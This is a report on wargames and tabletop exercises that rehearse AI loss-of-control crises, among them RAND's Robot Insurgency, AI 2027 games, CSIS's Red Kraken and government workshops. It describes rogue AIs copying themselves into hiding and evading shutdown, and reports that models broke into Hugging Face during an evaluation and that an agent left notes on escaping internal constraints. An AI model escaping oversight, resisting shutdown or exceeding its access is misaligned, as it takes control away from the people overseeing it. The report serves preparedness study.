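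The game's rules required each AI to put principles such as human rights first and to obey its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives to a model, second. AIs with different system prompts often came into conflict. During a power struggle inside a US company, it therefore mattered who was physically at the computers and could write the prompt. A faction that controlled those computers could direct a huge workforce of AIs without retraining any of them.

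One reader of Kwa's account objected that a handful of AI factions was far too few, since real systems already run as thousands or millions of separate agents with different instructions. The game allowed many small groups, but computing power was very unequally divided among them. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres, all working from more or less the same instructions, were 20% of the world's AI population at the start and at one point slightly more than half. The five largest factions held about 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. Smaller AIs could cause trouble or raise the alarm, but they had little power to decide the outcome. Focusing on a few factions is reasonable as long as a few companies own most of the hardware, but it would not be if large numbers of people could run equally good models on their own machines.

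Players also attacked the hardware directly, using conventional missiles to destroy data centres. This removed much of the world's computing power and made Taiwan's chip factories more valuable. For example, if the world had 50 months' worth of Taiwanese production in use, one more month would add 2%. After strikes that destroyed 80% of that stock, the same month's output would add 10%. Bombing data centres to slow AI down could therefore give both sides a stronger reason to fight over Taiwan.

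### A worldwide shutdown that came too late

In another game that used the *AI 2027* scenario, players in Washington faced an AI that openly went rogue, and governments responded by unplugging all servers worldwide. The players, who included well-known AI thinkers and current or former government officials, still concluded that they had lost. The participant who described the game did not name its organisers, so it is unclear whether it was one of the AI Futures Project's own sessions.

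The players took a few months of game time to complete the shutdown. By then, a highly intelligent AI had copied itself to a few computers and gone into hiding. At the end of the game, most players agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone and rebuild its power, perhaps by hacking or manipulating people.

The players judged this a defeat but did not play it out. They played no further turns in which the AI, on its few hidden computers, would have had to find money, obtain more hardware and avoid a worldwide search. Someone who doubts that a superintelligence could do much with so little equipment could call the same final position a partial success, because governments had deprived the AI of nearly all its computing power. The players were pessimistic because they believed that extreme intelligence can make up for scarce resources, which the game did not test.

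The participant also pointed out that by switching off every advanced AI, the players had removed any that might have helped them against the one in hiding. A few computers are negligible next to thousands of working data centres, but after a complete shutdown they may be running the only advanced AI left. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has discussed the assumption that if people can build AI that truly shares their goals, it should be able to compete for power as effectively as a rogue AI, and the side with more resources should win. On that assumption, the shutdown gave up humanity's advantage in resources.

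The argument works only if people can tell which AIs are on their side. Officials who have just seen one system turn on them have good reason to suspect others, particularly those built with the same methods. If they leave the others running and several turn out to be misaligned, they face a worse problem than a single escaped AI on a few computers. The participant also asked whether people who rely on friendly AI for defence would have to keep making it more powerful indefinitely, in case a rogue AI was still hiding somewhere.

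The speed of a shutdown matters on either view. One that took months gave the AI time to prepare, while one that took a day might have caught it before it could copy itself. The players in Kwa's first game avoided the problem by pausing development before they had a rogue system.

### Versions by other groups

Contrary Research adapted the exercise for a retreat, with five teams in a world inspired by *AI 2027*. The teams negotiate and then submit their decisions privately, and an AI game master resolves them all at once. The game uses no dice, so the results depend on the teams' strategies and on how the game master judges them. In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the AI Futures Project sought a developer for an online version in which language models could play the other characters. It hoped that millions of people would eventually try it.

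Animal-welfare campaigners moved furthest from the original subject. They first ran the *AI 2027* exercise unchanged to learn how it worked, then wrote a new scenario to test whether their usual tactics would still be effective if AI progressed rapidly. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the movement met in Warsaw and played four rounds of the new scenario in three hours. It was set in 2029, with China introducing an AI-run system for farming caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa.

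Campaigns against the system had little effect on consumers, who cared more about cheap and reliable food. Vegan employees at a major AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming, and the strike briefly worked. But once US companies developed AGI, the strikers were replaceable, and the US government ordered the company to fire them. A pause agreement between the United States and China soon collapsed, and by the last round the two countries were close to a world war.

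Several participants left convinced that their movement had less time than they had thought. The organisers were more cautious and presented the results as a starting point for thinking about strategy, not as a prediction. Players spent so much of the session on the AI race that the organisers considered requiring more of their actions to be about animals in any future game.

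## How did US officials and analysts respond to a simulated rogue AI?

In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, participants play senior US officials advising the President on a deadly cyberattack. At first they do not know who launched it, but they later learn that uncontrolled AI agents did. RAND ran the scenario four times in 2025 with 50 people, none of whom played the AI. In every run, the discussion focused on who was responsible, because a good response to a Chinese attack would make it very hard to respond well to a rogue AI.

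### The "Day After" format

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI runs a series of these exercises called Infinite Potential. They follow the "Day After" method, which RAND had used to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to information warfare in 1995, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain the thinking behind the series in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. They expect US government policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises and particular incidents rather than in advance, because the effects could be enormous and nobody knows what form they will take. If they are right, officials can still prepare by writing contingency plans, and an exercise can help show which plans are missing.

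Robot Insurgency simulates a two-hour meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that prepares national security decisions for the President. The facilitator chairs the meeting as National Security Advisor. Each of the 10 to 16 players takes a post on the committee and represents that post's interests, but does not have to imitate anyone who has held it.

In both turns, an expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers their questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of US goals, the options and their possible consequences. The players are given a set of possible actions drawn up by their fictional staffs, and they finish by recommending a course to the President. At the end, they look back at their first decisions, and some groups also work backwards from the crisis, which RAND calls backcasting.

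Notetakers record the judgements that the players' recommendations depend on, the capabilities the players wish the government had, and the "playbooks", or response plans, that they think somebody should write. They include needs that the discussion only implies as well as direct requests. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then compare the notes from different runs, so the published findings are partly the analysts' interpretation. For example, players asked which machines they could switch off without switching off everything, and the analysts inferred that the government needs to know which robots and control systems are in use across the country.

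### From an unexplained attack to runaway agents

The scenario takes place in late 2025 or early 2026, with technology and world politics much as they were when the players met. In the first turn, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the United States. It struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power networks. RAND calls these cyber-physical systems, meaning physical equipment controlled by software. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks in other countries but cannot say who is behind them. The committee must consider whether to take military action against suspected states, whether to shut down digital systems, and how to prevent another attack.

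When the committee meets again a week later, the AI agents behind the attack have spread worldwide and begun to act on their own, for instance by taking control of factories. They are damaging economies, armed forces and societies. The players must recommend new measures and decide whether their earlier ones still make sense.

RAND designed the scenario to cover both a state's use of AI in a cyberattack and a loss of control over AI. An escaped AI would have to act through computer networks, at least initially, so officials might see similar early signs in either case. The research team emphasised loss of control because the potential harm is so large, although how this would happen is unclear.

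The players talked so much about attribution, the work of identifying an attacker, partly because RAND withheld the attacker's identity and invited them to discuss it. Every group also discussed military options and a possible shutdown, which is unsurprising because the opening situation included both. How the players wanted to respond to each suspect is more informative, because RAND left that to them.

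### Who took part

RAND invited people from the Departments of Defense (now the Department of War), State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. The former officials included deputy secretaries from several administrations. The organisers started with offices that deal with AI policy, then added national security agencies whose work AGI might affect. They also took recommendations from other invitees and RAND's AI specialists. They wanted both technical and non-technical policymakers, since a real committee would probably have both. People already interested in AI were still easier to find this way than people who were not.

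In the table below, "principals" are people who have held top government posts, and the analysts came from RAND, universities and other research organisations.

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
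| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of them played in the fourth run. The third run had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Smith and colleagues do not separate the officials' views from the analysts'. However, points raised in all four runs are the best evidence of what experienced officials would ask for, because everyone in the fourth run had worked in government. A point raised in only one or two runs could have come entirely from analysts.

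### China, terrorists or an AI

During the first turn, all four groups debated who had carried out the attack. Players said an attack by China would be an act of war, and they would want a forceful response that also discouraged China from moving elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would have to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

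The United States would find it very hard to rush forces towards Taiwan to pre-empt China while asking the Chinese government for close cooperation on computer networks, so the choice is mainly between confronting China and working with it. If an AI was to blame, mobilising against China would alienate a partner the United States urgently needed. But if China was behind the attack, asking it for help could reveal weaknesses in US networks and leave Taiwan exposed.

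After learning that AI agents had carried out the attack, players still wanted to know who had built or owned the agents and whether the attack was an accident. If the agents had escaped from a Chinese laboratory by mistake, for example, the United States might hold China responsible for the deaths but still need the laboratory's engineers to explain how the agents worked.

Officials have similar trouble when no AI is involved. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, by Harding and Dickson, describes wargames about deadly cyberattacks held at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In a passage reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025), they report that players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind the attack. One comment from the games was, "We need to stall for time, yet take forceful action."

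All four groups in Robot Insurgency also worried about further attacks, and players said that uncertainty about what would happen next would push them towards more aggressive and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. This pressure to act conflicted with their doubt about who had attacked, which was a reason to wait. A real committee in the same position might be tempted to settle on a culprit too early, because naming one would let it choose a plan.

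In every run, several players wanted the government to invest in faster analysis and attribution of AI-enabled attacks, but they were unsure what form this should take. Most of the relevant experts work for private companies, so some players suggested a standing arrangement for AI developers to help in an emergency. Others wanted to capture and study copies of the rogue model. Either way, the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for much of its information about what the agents were doing.

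### What to do before anyone knows

The players also looked for "no-regret" measures, meaning those worth taking whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Even so, isolating a data centre would cut off everyone who relied on it. The players recognised this problem and asked for estimates of the social and economic side effects of emergency measures.

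The players were most doubtful about shutting down machines. Every group wanted to switch off systems that might be infected but questioned whether the government could do it on a large scale. Shutting down everything would be extremely disruptive, and a targeted shutdown requires officials to know which systems are most at risk, which the players did not. When they tried to decide which infrastructure to unplug first, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. That list covers broad parts of the economy, such as energy and water, so officials cannot use it to choose which power station or pump to disconnect.

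The government would also need help from the companies that make, sell and operate the robots. Some of those companies would be foreign, since many robots in the United States are imported. In a crisis that began with suspicion of China, a Chinese manufacturer might have to help disable its own robots in American factories.

Players could avoid some of these problems by arranging for shutdown switches beforehand. In the two runs where groups discussed this while backcasting, they raised concerns about security and civil rights. A switch that let officials stop any networked vehicle would be useful in an emergency, but a hacker could exploit it and a government could abuse it. It would also be hard to persuade the many companies that sell networked products to install shutdown switches.

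### Fighting the AI and cooperating with Beijing

Once the players knew they were dealing with a rogue AI, all four groups wanted to attack it, but they were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can disable electronics over an area. They also expected much of the world's critical infrastructure to be compromised, perhaps beyond easy recovery. Every group therefore wanted backup systems for essential services such as finance, food and health care.

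At least some players in each run also thought the United States would need AI to defend against AI-enabled cyberattacks, and they wanted a plan for continuing AI research and development during an attack. This could conflict with the other measures, because isolating data centres or destroying electronics might remove computing power the defenders needed. The players who unplugged every server in the *AI 2027* scenario faced the same trade-off and gave up all their own advanced AI.

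All four groups considered international cooperation, including with China, vital to countering the rogue AI. They wanted diplomatic plans ready in advance because there would be too little time to create them during the crisis. They also suggested setting up a back channel to Beijing beforehand, so that officials on both sides would already be familiar with the danger. The channel could be especially valuable in the scenario's first week, when American officials might be preparing for war with China, whose help they would soon need.

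Players worried that China or another state might take advantage while the United States was dealing with the attack, and they wanted ways to deter this. Some deterrent measures could make cooperation harder. For example, extra naval patrols near Taiwan might reassure US allies but also convince Beijing that the talk of a rogue AI was a pretext.

Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far by the second turn. RAND had written the extent of that spread into the scenario, so the players were judging an advanced outbreak and might have been more hopeful about one that officials discovered within hours. Their pessimism helps explain why they put so much weight on preparation.

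The players' wish for a response plan also matched what RAND staff were already recommending. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, urged legislators to have plans ready for contingencies including loss of control. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, advised policymakers to establish a framework for decisions about AI-enabled cyberattacks. The exercise was set up to find missing plans, so the players' wish for one supports this advice less strongly than their specific complaints about what they could not do.

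### Communications, the public and the AI's motives

Players in only one of the four runs pointed out that the rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. If so, officials could not trust their usual ways of contacting each other and would need a secure alternative. This point is far more important than its single mention suggests, because it affects almost everything else the groups recommended. All four wanted large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments, which would be difficult if the AI could listen to calls, block them or impersonate the callers.

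The public's reaction came up in two runs. At first, these groups mainly wanted to keep panic from interfering with their response. Once the AI's role became clear, they also considered how people might protect themselves. Some players thought the threat justified a kind of civil defence, in which civilians might destroy dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes could make the damage worse and destroy equipment needed to end the crisis. Smashing a delivery robot might stop an attack, for example, but cutting power to a local control centre might black out a hospital. Neither group settled on what to ask of the public, though both wanted a plan for communicating with it.

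The fear of public panic may be a habit of this kind of planning. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, argues that US debates about cybersecurity have relied for decades on a story in which catastrophe is inevitable and the public panics. He is criticizing AI companies' planning for a major cyberattack and does not discuss Robot Insurgency. But nobody in RAND's exercise plays the public, so the players could not find out whether their fears were justified.

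Players also wanted to understand the rogue AI's psychology, because they had to guess its goals to choose a response and thought that understanding its motives better might help them communicate with it. For instance, an AI trying to avoid shutdown might accept a promise to preserve a copy of it, while one that was simply malfunctioning would have nothing to negotiate about. The exercise could not test either approach because RAND's agents never respond and have no known motives. Players also suggested writing rules of engagement for such an opponent, since existing military rules do not cover an autonomous adversary that exists mainly in computer networks.

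### RAND's other scenarios

Rich Girven, who works on the series, wrote in October 2025 that RAND had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours per exercise, that is about 13 people in each. Of the scenarios whose results are discussed here, Robot Insurgency deals most directly with loss of control.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of a scenario about a race to AGI. The players first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then said it had already reached AGI and asked the government for support. Players had to judge whether these technical claims were true, and whether being first would give a country a lasting advantage.

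The players disagreed about China. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. In Robot Insurgency, by contrast, all the groups favoured cooperation once the script had an expert confirm that a rogue AI was attacking everyone. Real governments would probably have to decide whether to cooperate before their advisers agreed on how dangerous AI was.

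*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of this biological weapons scenario with 119 participants. Someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped to create, and it causes a pandemic while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The AI remains under human control, and the main problem is how people use it. Players argued over whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, much as the Robot Insurgency players wanted quicker analysis of cyberattacks.

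Girven said that another scenario, Cyber Surprise, would also have its own after-action report, and he promised a synthesis of results from different scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026), a partial synthesis published on 16 November 2026, covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. One scenario is an economic crisis, and the other concerns business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly. The synthesis adds little about rogue AI, but it suggests that officials could face economic upheaval and an AI emergency with the same overstretched institutions.

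The reports on Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, Viral Uplift and the two economic and social scenarios cover 46 runs in total. RAND has now run hundreds of simulations, so these reports describe only a small part of what its researchers have observed.

### Funding and planned tests

RAND started the Robot Insurgency project itself and paid for it from its own income and from donations. The donors included Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Founders Pledge, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on the risks of AI. Several of these donors support efforts to prevent AI catastrophes, but RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations.

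Smith and colleagues present their results as an initial view of the issues policymakers might face. They do not claim that their list of capabilities is complete or that the players' preferred measures would work. Four short runs are also too few to show how often officials would choose a particular response.

They propose to test some of the players' ideas by running the scenario again with changes. Players might be able to analyse and attribute the attack quickly, or the country might already have invested in protecting its infrastructure. Future groups could also receive a finished response plan and look for its faults. If the groups are otherwise similar, comparing the runs with quick attribution to the original ones could show whether it changes what players decide. If players who knew within an hour that an AI was responsible still spent the meeting preparing for war with China, faster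 attribution would be less useful than the first four groups believed.

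## What have other governments, armed forces and AI companies rehearsed?

Outside RAND's US series, most publicly documented official exercises concern people using AI to attack other people. IST ran a simulation in Washington centered on loss of control, and a government workshop in Ottawa discussed it as one of five possible futures. AI companies also hold exercises but have disclosed very little about them.

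### A government's own AI in criminal hands

RAND Europe ran "Day After" exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each country's session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. The scenario involved misuse rather than loss of control, with criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks.

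The players' government had publicly backed and funded the company that made FlowGPT. If they acted against the company, they would be admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a business they had treated as a national asset. They also had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they relied on the developer's account of its risks, even though the developer stood to lose the most if FlowGPT was suspended.

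In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safety constraints. Anyone could download it and run a copy. The government had some influence over FlowGPT's developer, which could, for example, close suspicious accounts, but none over copies on criminals' own computers. The players therefore had to focus more on protecting the likely targets.

Shamir and colleagues report that players spent time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis or a routine operational problem. They wanted governments to agree in advance on thresholds for escalation. The players in Robot Insurgency needed a threshold less because their scenario opened with a deadly attack. A real loss of control might begin more like the European scenario, with a series of minor intrusions that no single agency considers an emergency.

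National agencies also had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first. Players wanted regular reviews of cyberdefences and enough technical staff to evaluate AI models independently. They suggested using public funding and government contracts to get more information from developers. They preferred to give specific advice to the people and organisations most at risk rather than issue a broad public warning or stay silent. They debated whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries. They found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis.

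The government's conflict of interest was unsurprisingly prominent in all three countries, because the organisers had written it into the scenario. The players' dependence on the developer for information is more relevant to loss of control. If an AI escaped from a company, that company might have the only complete records of what the system had done and a strong reason to play down its mistakes. Restricting customers' access would also achieve little once the AI was running elsewhere, much as with the open-weight model in the second turn.

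### Ambiguous signs of an escape

IST's simulation took place on 8 April 2025, alongside a Johns Hopkins University technology symposium. Players represented US bodies such as the Central Intelligence Agency and the State Department, as well as foreign governments including China's. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. Later they learned of possible foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and signs that China might have developed AGI.

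In Robot Insurgency, an expert eventually tells the players that AI agents are responsible, whereas the IST players had to work with incomplete and uncertain information as the situation developed. Suppose an intelligence report suggested that a company's AI was copying itself to outside computers. The report could be accurate, the company could have misread its own records, or a foreign government could have planted the evidence to make the United States shut down a leading laboratory. A forceful response would make sense if the report were accurate but could do serious damage otherwise.

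The teams discussed how to verify the intelligence, contain the AI and respond in proportion, and what the law and ethics would allow. IST does not report what they decided. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the contingencies, and thought it might be impossible to write one that covered them all. RAND's players also noticed the missing plan but were more hopeful that somebody could write it. Even if no single plan can cover every contingency, officials could decide beforehand who may order a data centre to disconnect, or how to reach a company's security staff at night, without knowing how the crisis will start.

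IST concluded that current crisis responses may not suit the speed and ambiguity of threats from AI. This is plausible, but one workshop is weak evidence for it. The participants first studied IST's own research on AI risks, which probably influenced what they looked for, and they did not test an agency's actual emergency procedures.

### Five futures in Ottawa

Two weeks earlier, on 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a broader, full-day workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes five scenarios for 2030 that differ in how capable AI becomes, how well people can control it and how many developers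 are at the forefront.

| Scenario | State of AI in 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About today's level, but easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyberdefences |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, but short of AGI and mostly controllable | People gradually lose their role in decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | Extremely fast, AI-driven war | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
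| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate internationally so that it serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Human extinction or permanent loss of power | Cooperate internationally to prevent its development |

The workshop was closer to strategic planning than to a crisis exercise. Participants considered what each future would mean for security and what governments could do now, rather than managing an emergency hour by hour. For the rogue superintelligence, Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest only prevention. They recommend that no one build AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the global risk tolerable. This would be little help to an official who learned that an uncontrollable system already existed, but if such a system really were beyond human control, prevention might be the only response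 worth planning.

The main finding is that governments must prepare for the full range of scenarios, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. The organisers chose the five scenarios to draw attention to neglected dangers, not because they considered them the most likely.

### British preparations

The United Kingdom already runs large emergency exercises on other subjects. *Emergencies* (Jarvis, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, describes annual "Tier 1" exercises that include ministers, senior officials, the devolved governments, local emergency services, businesses and charities. Every government department took part in the 2025 exercise, which was about a pandemic, along with thousands of people from all regions of the country.

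In February 2026, Jarvis told Parliament that the AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology includes loss-of-control scenarios. The separate National Risk Register, whose scenarios inform emergency planning, treats AI as a chronic risk, a category for medium- to long-term challenges. An AI that escaped and spread within a few days would not fit that category.

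A member of Parliament also asked what mechanisms coordinated preparedness for loss of control across government. In his March 2026 reply, the minister Kanishka Narayan wrote almost entirely about research, citing work at the AI Security Institute and the Alignment Project, a fund of up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems in line with people's goals. He did not mention an exercise, an emergency plan or a coordinating body. However, a short written answer is not a complete inventory, and the government might not want to publish such plans.

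The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has proposed regular tests of the UK's readiness for an AI emergency, with leading AI companies taking part. According to *Preparing for AI emergencies*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the centre also wants ministers to have the power to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models during a crisis. Companies would have to report serious incidents. The House of Lords Library notes that the UK has no AI-specific legislation, so these ideas remain proposals. An exercise held before such a law exists might still be useful for showing which powers ministers would lack.

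### Playing against an AI opponent

Members of the US Congress have played a wargame against an AI, but the AI represented a foreign government. On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran the game for members of the House committees on homeland security and on competition with China. A bipartisan team played the US government against Red Kraken, an AI agent that represented the Chinese government. CSIS had trained it on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

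CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game whose scenario begins in summer 2027, with Chinese forces effectively quarantining Taiwan and preparing cyberattacks on the transport networks that the US military would need. Each side divided a limited supply of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved newer weaknesses, such as stolen login details and the software that plans deliveries. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

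The US team spread its defences widely. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days. In the second move, the US team protected major transport hubs, and the agent added attacks on logistics software and the companies that connect shippers with terminals. In the third, it attacked the data and AI tools used to forecast demand and route cargo. It aimed more to delay American forces while Washington decided what to do than to cause permanent damage.

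CSIS takes the game as evidence that an adaptive agent makes exercises more realistic and can imitate Beijing effectively. But the rules explain some of the agent's success. Suppose each side had 20 tokens and the US team put two on each target. An attacker who could see this could put five on each of four targets and win all four. The defender would lead by two tokens at the other six, which is too few to win any of them. Any competent opponent that moved second could exploit this, even without imitating Beijing.

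CSIS nevertheless wants Congress to fund more games with AI opponents in the security agencies, and to test the provisions of new bills against such an opponent while drafting them. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) also reports plans for US Marines and other service members to fight an AI-controlled enemy in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. These games give people practice against a fast and adaptable opponent, which would be useful if an AI escaped. They do not cover the harder early questions of loss of control, such as whether the AI is acting alone and which of one's own systems it has already compromised.

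The timing of the Red Kraken game makes this gap more noticeable. OpenAI had just disclosed that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had got onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to achieve their test's goal. CSIS cites the break-in as a reason to study AI-enabled cyberattacks, but its game had the members of Congress defend against China.

### An accident that nobody would believe

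Unofficial talks between the United States and China have dealt more directly with AI that acts in ways its owners did not intend. In these "Track 2" dialogues, former officials and other experts meet without formally representing their governments. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes one series that began discussing AI in about 2018 and used simulated scenarios to examine it.

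In one role-play involving two fictional countries, a faulty algorithm caused one country's weapon to hit an aircraft and kill the other country's pilot. The country that owned the weapon had to convince the other that it had not ordered the attack. Participants quickly realised that neither government would believe such an explanation when relations were tense. A former senior US official who took part said this was an "eye-opener" for the Chinese participants, who had preferred to discuss general principles.

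The owner of the faulty weapon knew the truth but could not prove it, whereas RAND's players were the victims of an attack and could not tell whether a state or an AI was responsible. Both problems could occur together in a real crisis. China might truthfully tell Washington that an AI had escaped from one of its laboratories, and American officials would have good reason to suspect a cover story.

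The participants then worked on shared definitions, standards for testing military AI and rules for investigating accidents. Neither country would be likely to let the other inspect its weapons after a death. The former official therefore wanted standards that would give each side some confidence that the other had found the cause and would keep the weapon out of use until it was fixed. Similar standards for an escaped AI would be harder to write, because investigators might need access to a company's most valuable model and the attack might still be under way.

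The informality of these talks helps people try out ideas. R. David Edelman, who has taken part in a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing for seven years, explains in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments can completely deny any connection with the results. Such conversations now also cover loss of control. In *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), Kelly, Beall and Elmgren describe a trip to China that spring to make the American case about the danger. They came away believing there was a basis for structured dialogue. A joint exercise on an escaped AI could follow, and it would let each side learn what evidence the other would need before accepting that an attack was an accident.

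### What AI companies practise

In CISA's 2024 exercise, the government and companies including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir worked out whom to contact in an emergency. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told Axios that the exercise dealt with threats the agency was already seeing. CISA planned to use the lessons in a guide to AI security incidents.

A list of contacts is a modest but practical result, since RAND's players were still asking for a standing arrangement with AI developers a year later. A company's security team can help trace an outside hacker, but if the company's own model is the attacker, officials may also need to reach the researchers who trained it and an executive with the authority to switch it off.

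By autumn 2026, senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were also privately working through what would happen if a catastrophe turned the public and politicians against them, according to the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). The executives thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. It could begin with a group of AI agents escaping from a company's internal tests, or with a person misusing a model that was already available.

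The planners assumed that Democrats would be stronger after the November elections and would move quickly to shut down AI. They expected this to be difficult because many members of Congress know little about the technology, the economy has come to depend on the construction of AI infrastructure, and people have already downloaded powerful open-weight models that no government can recall. The executives did not expect regulation to pass before a disaster, but they wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to afterwards, so much of the work was educating members of Congress.

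OpenAI confirmed that it holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of scenarios, and said it does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. According to Curi, many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months.

OpenAI's description could fit either a tabletop exercise or an ordinary planning meeting. It doesn't specify whether staff practise finding and stopping a runaway agent or only discuss what the company would do afterwards. Even a well-prepared political strategy would not contain the agent, and the two activities require different people. An engineer who can revoke an agent's access within minutes may have no part in a discussion about Congress.

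### What stays secret

Organisers often have good reasons for secrecy. At the Red Kraken game, reporters had to leave after receiving a summary of the scenario so that the players could speak freely, according to an account quoted in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026). The Ottawa workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. A detailed account of a failed response could also help attackers choose where to strike, or help someone sue the company involved.

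Because of this secrecy, the public record probably contains too many exercises in which players discover that there is no plan, and too few that show how well an actual plan works. Research organisations publish their exercises because publishing is their job, and they often design them to find gaps in policy. An agency or company that tests an existing plan has much less reason to publish the results. Some companies may never have rehearsed a loss of control at all, so a fuller record would not necessarily be more reassuring.

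Real incidents could provide a check, but companies control much of the information about them too. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, the think tank IAPS points out that policymakers and the public rely on voluntary disclosure to learn about the break-in. It wants Congress to ask whether OpenAI noticed the breach before Hugging Face did, what rules it had for alerting its leadership and the authorities, and whether its staff followed them. An internal exercise could have tested the same things by timing how long staff took to detect and report a runaway agent.

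Less prominent incidents may never become public. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) cites an OpenAI employee who told *TIME* that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while". It also cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes in the company's systems, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape internal constraints. Staff who know about such behaviour can build it into their exercises, while outside designers have to rely on leaks, published research and guesswork.

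## How do designers build a credible AI crisis?

A designer starts with the purpose of the exercise, because later choices often serve one purpose at the expense of another. In *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer who played The Endgame, the short game for about 40 people, describes plans for a successor. The new game is meant to educate the public, produce data and be fun, and the designer accepts that these aims may compete. For instance, giving each team a way to win makes play more satisfying but gives players motives that real officials would not have.

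Some problems do not need role-play. Avin and colleagues draw on earlier research to argue that it suits cases where the outcome depends on several parties' decisions, their options are unclear and many complex organisations may have to work together. An escaped AI fits that description, but a timed drill would be a better way to measure how quickly one company's engineers can cut off an agent's access.

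### Roles, dates and the pace of progress

Every player needs something useful to do. The Endgame originally had a European Union team, but it was gone by the time the game was previewed in Berkeley, apparently because its players had so little to do. The chip maker TSMC might also be dull to play, because it would mainly want to build chips and stay out of a war. A facilitator can speak for organisations like these.

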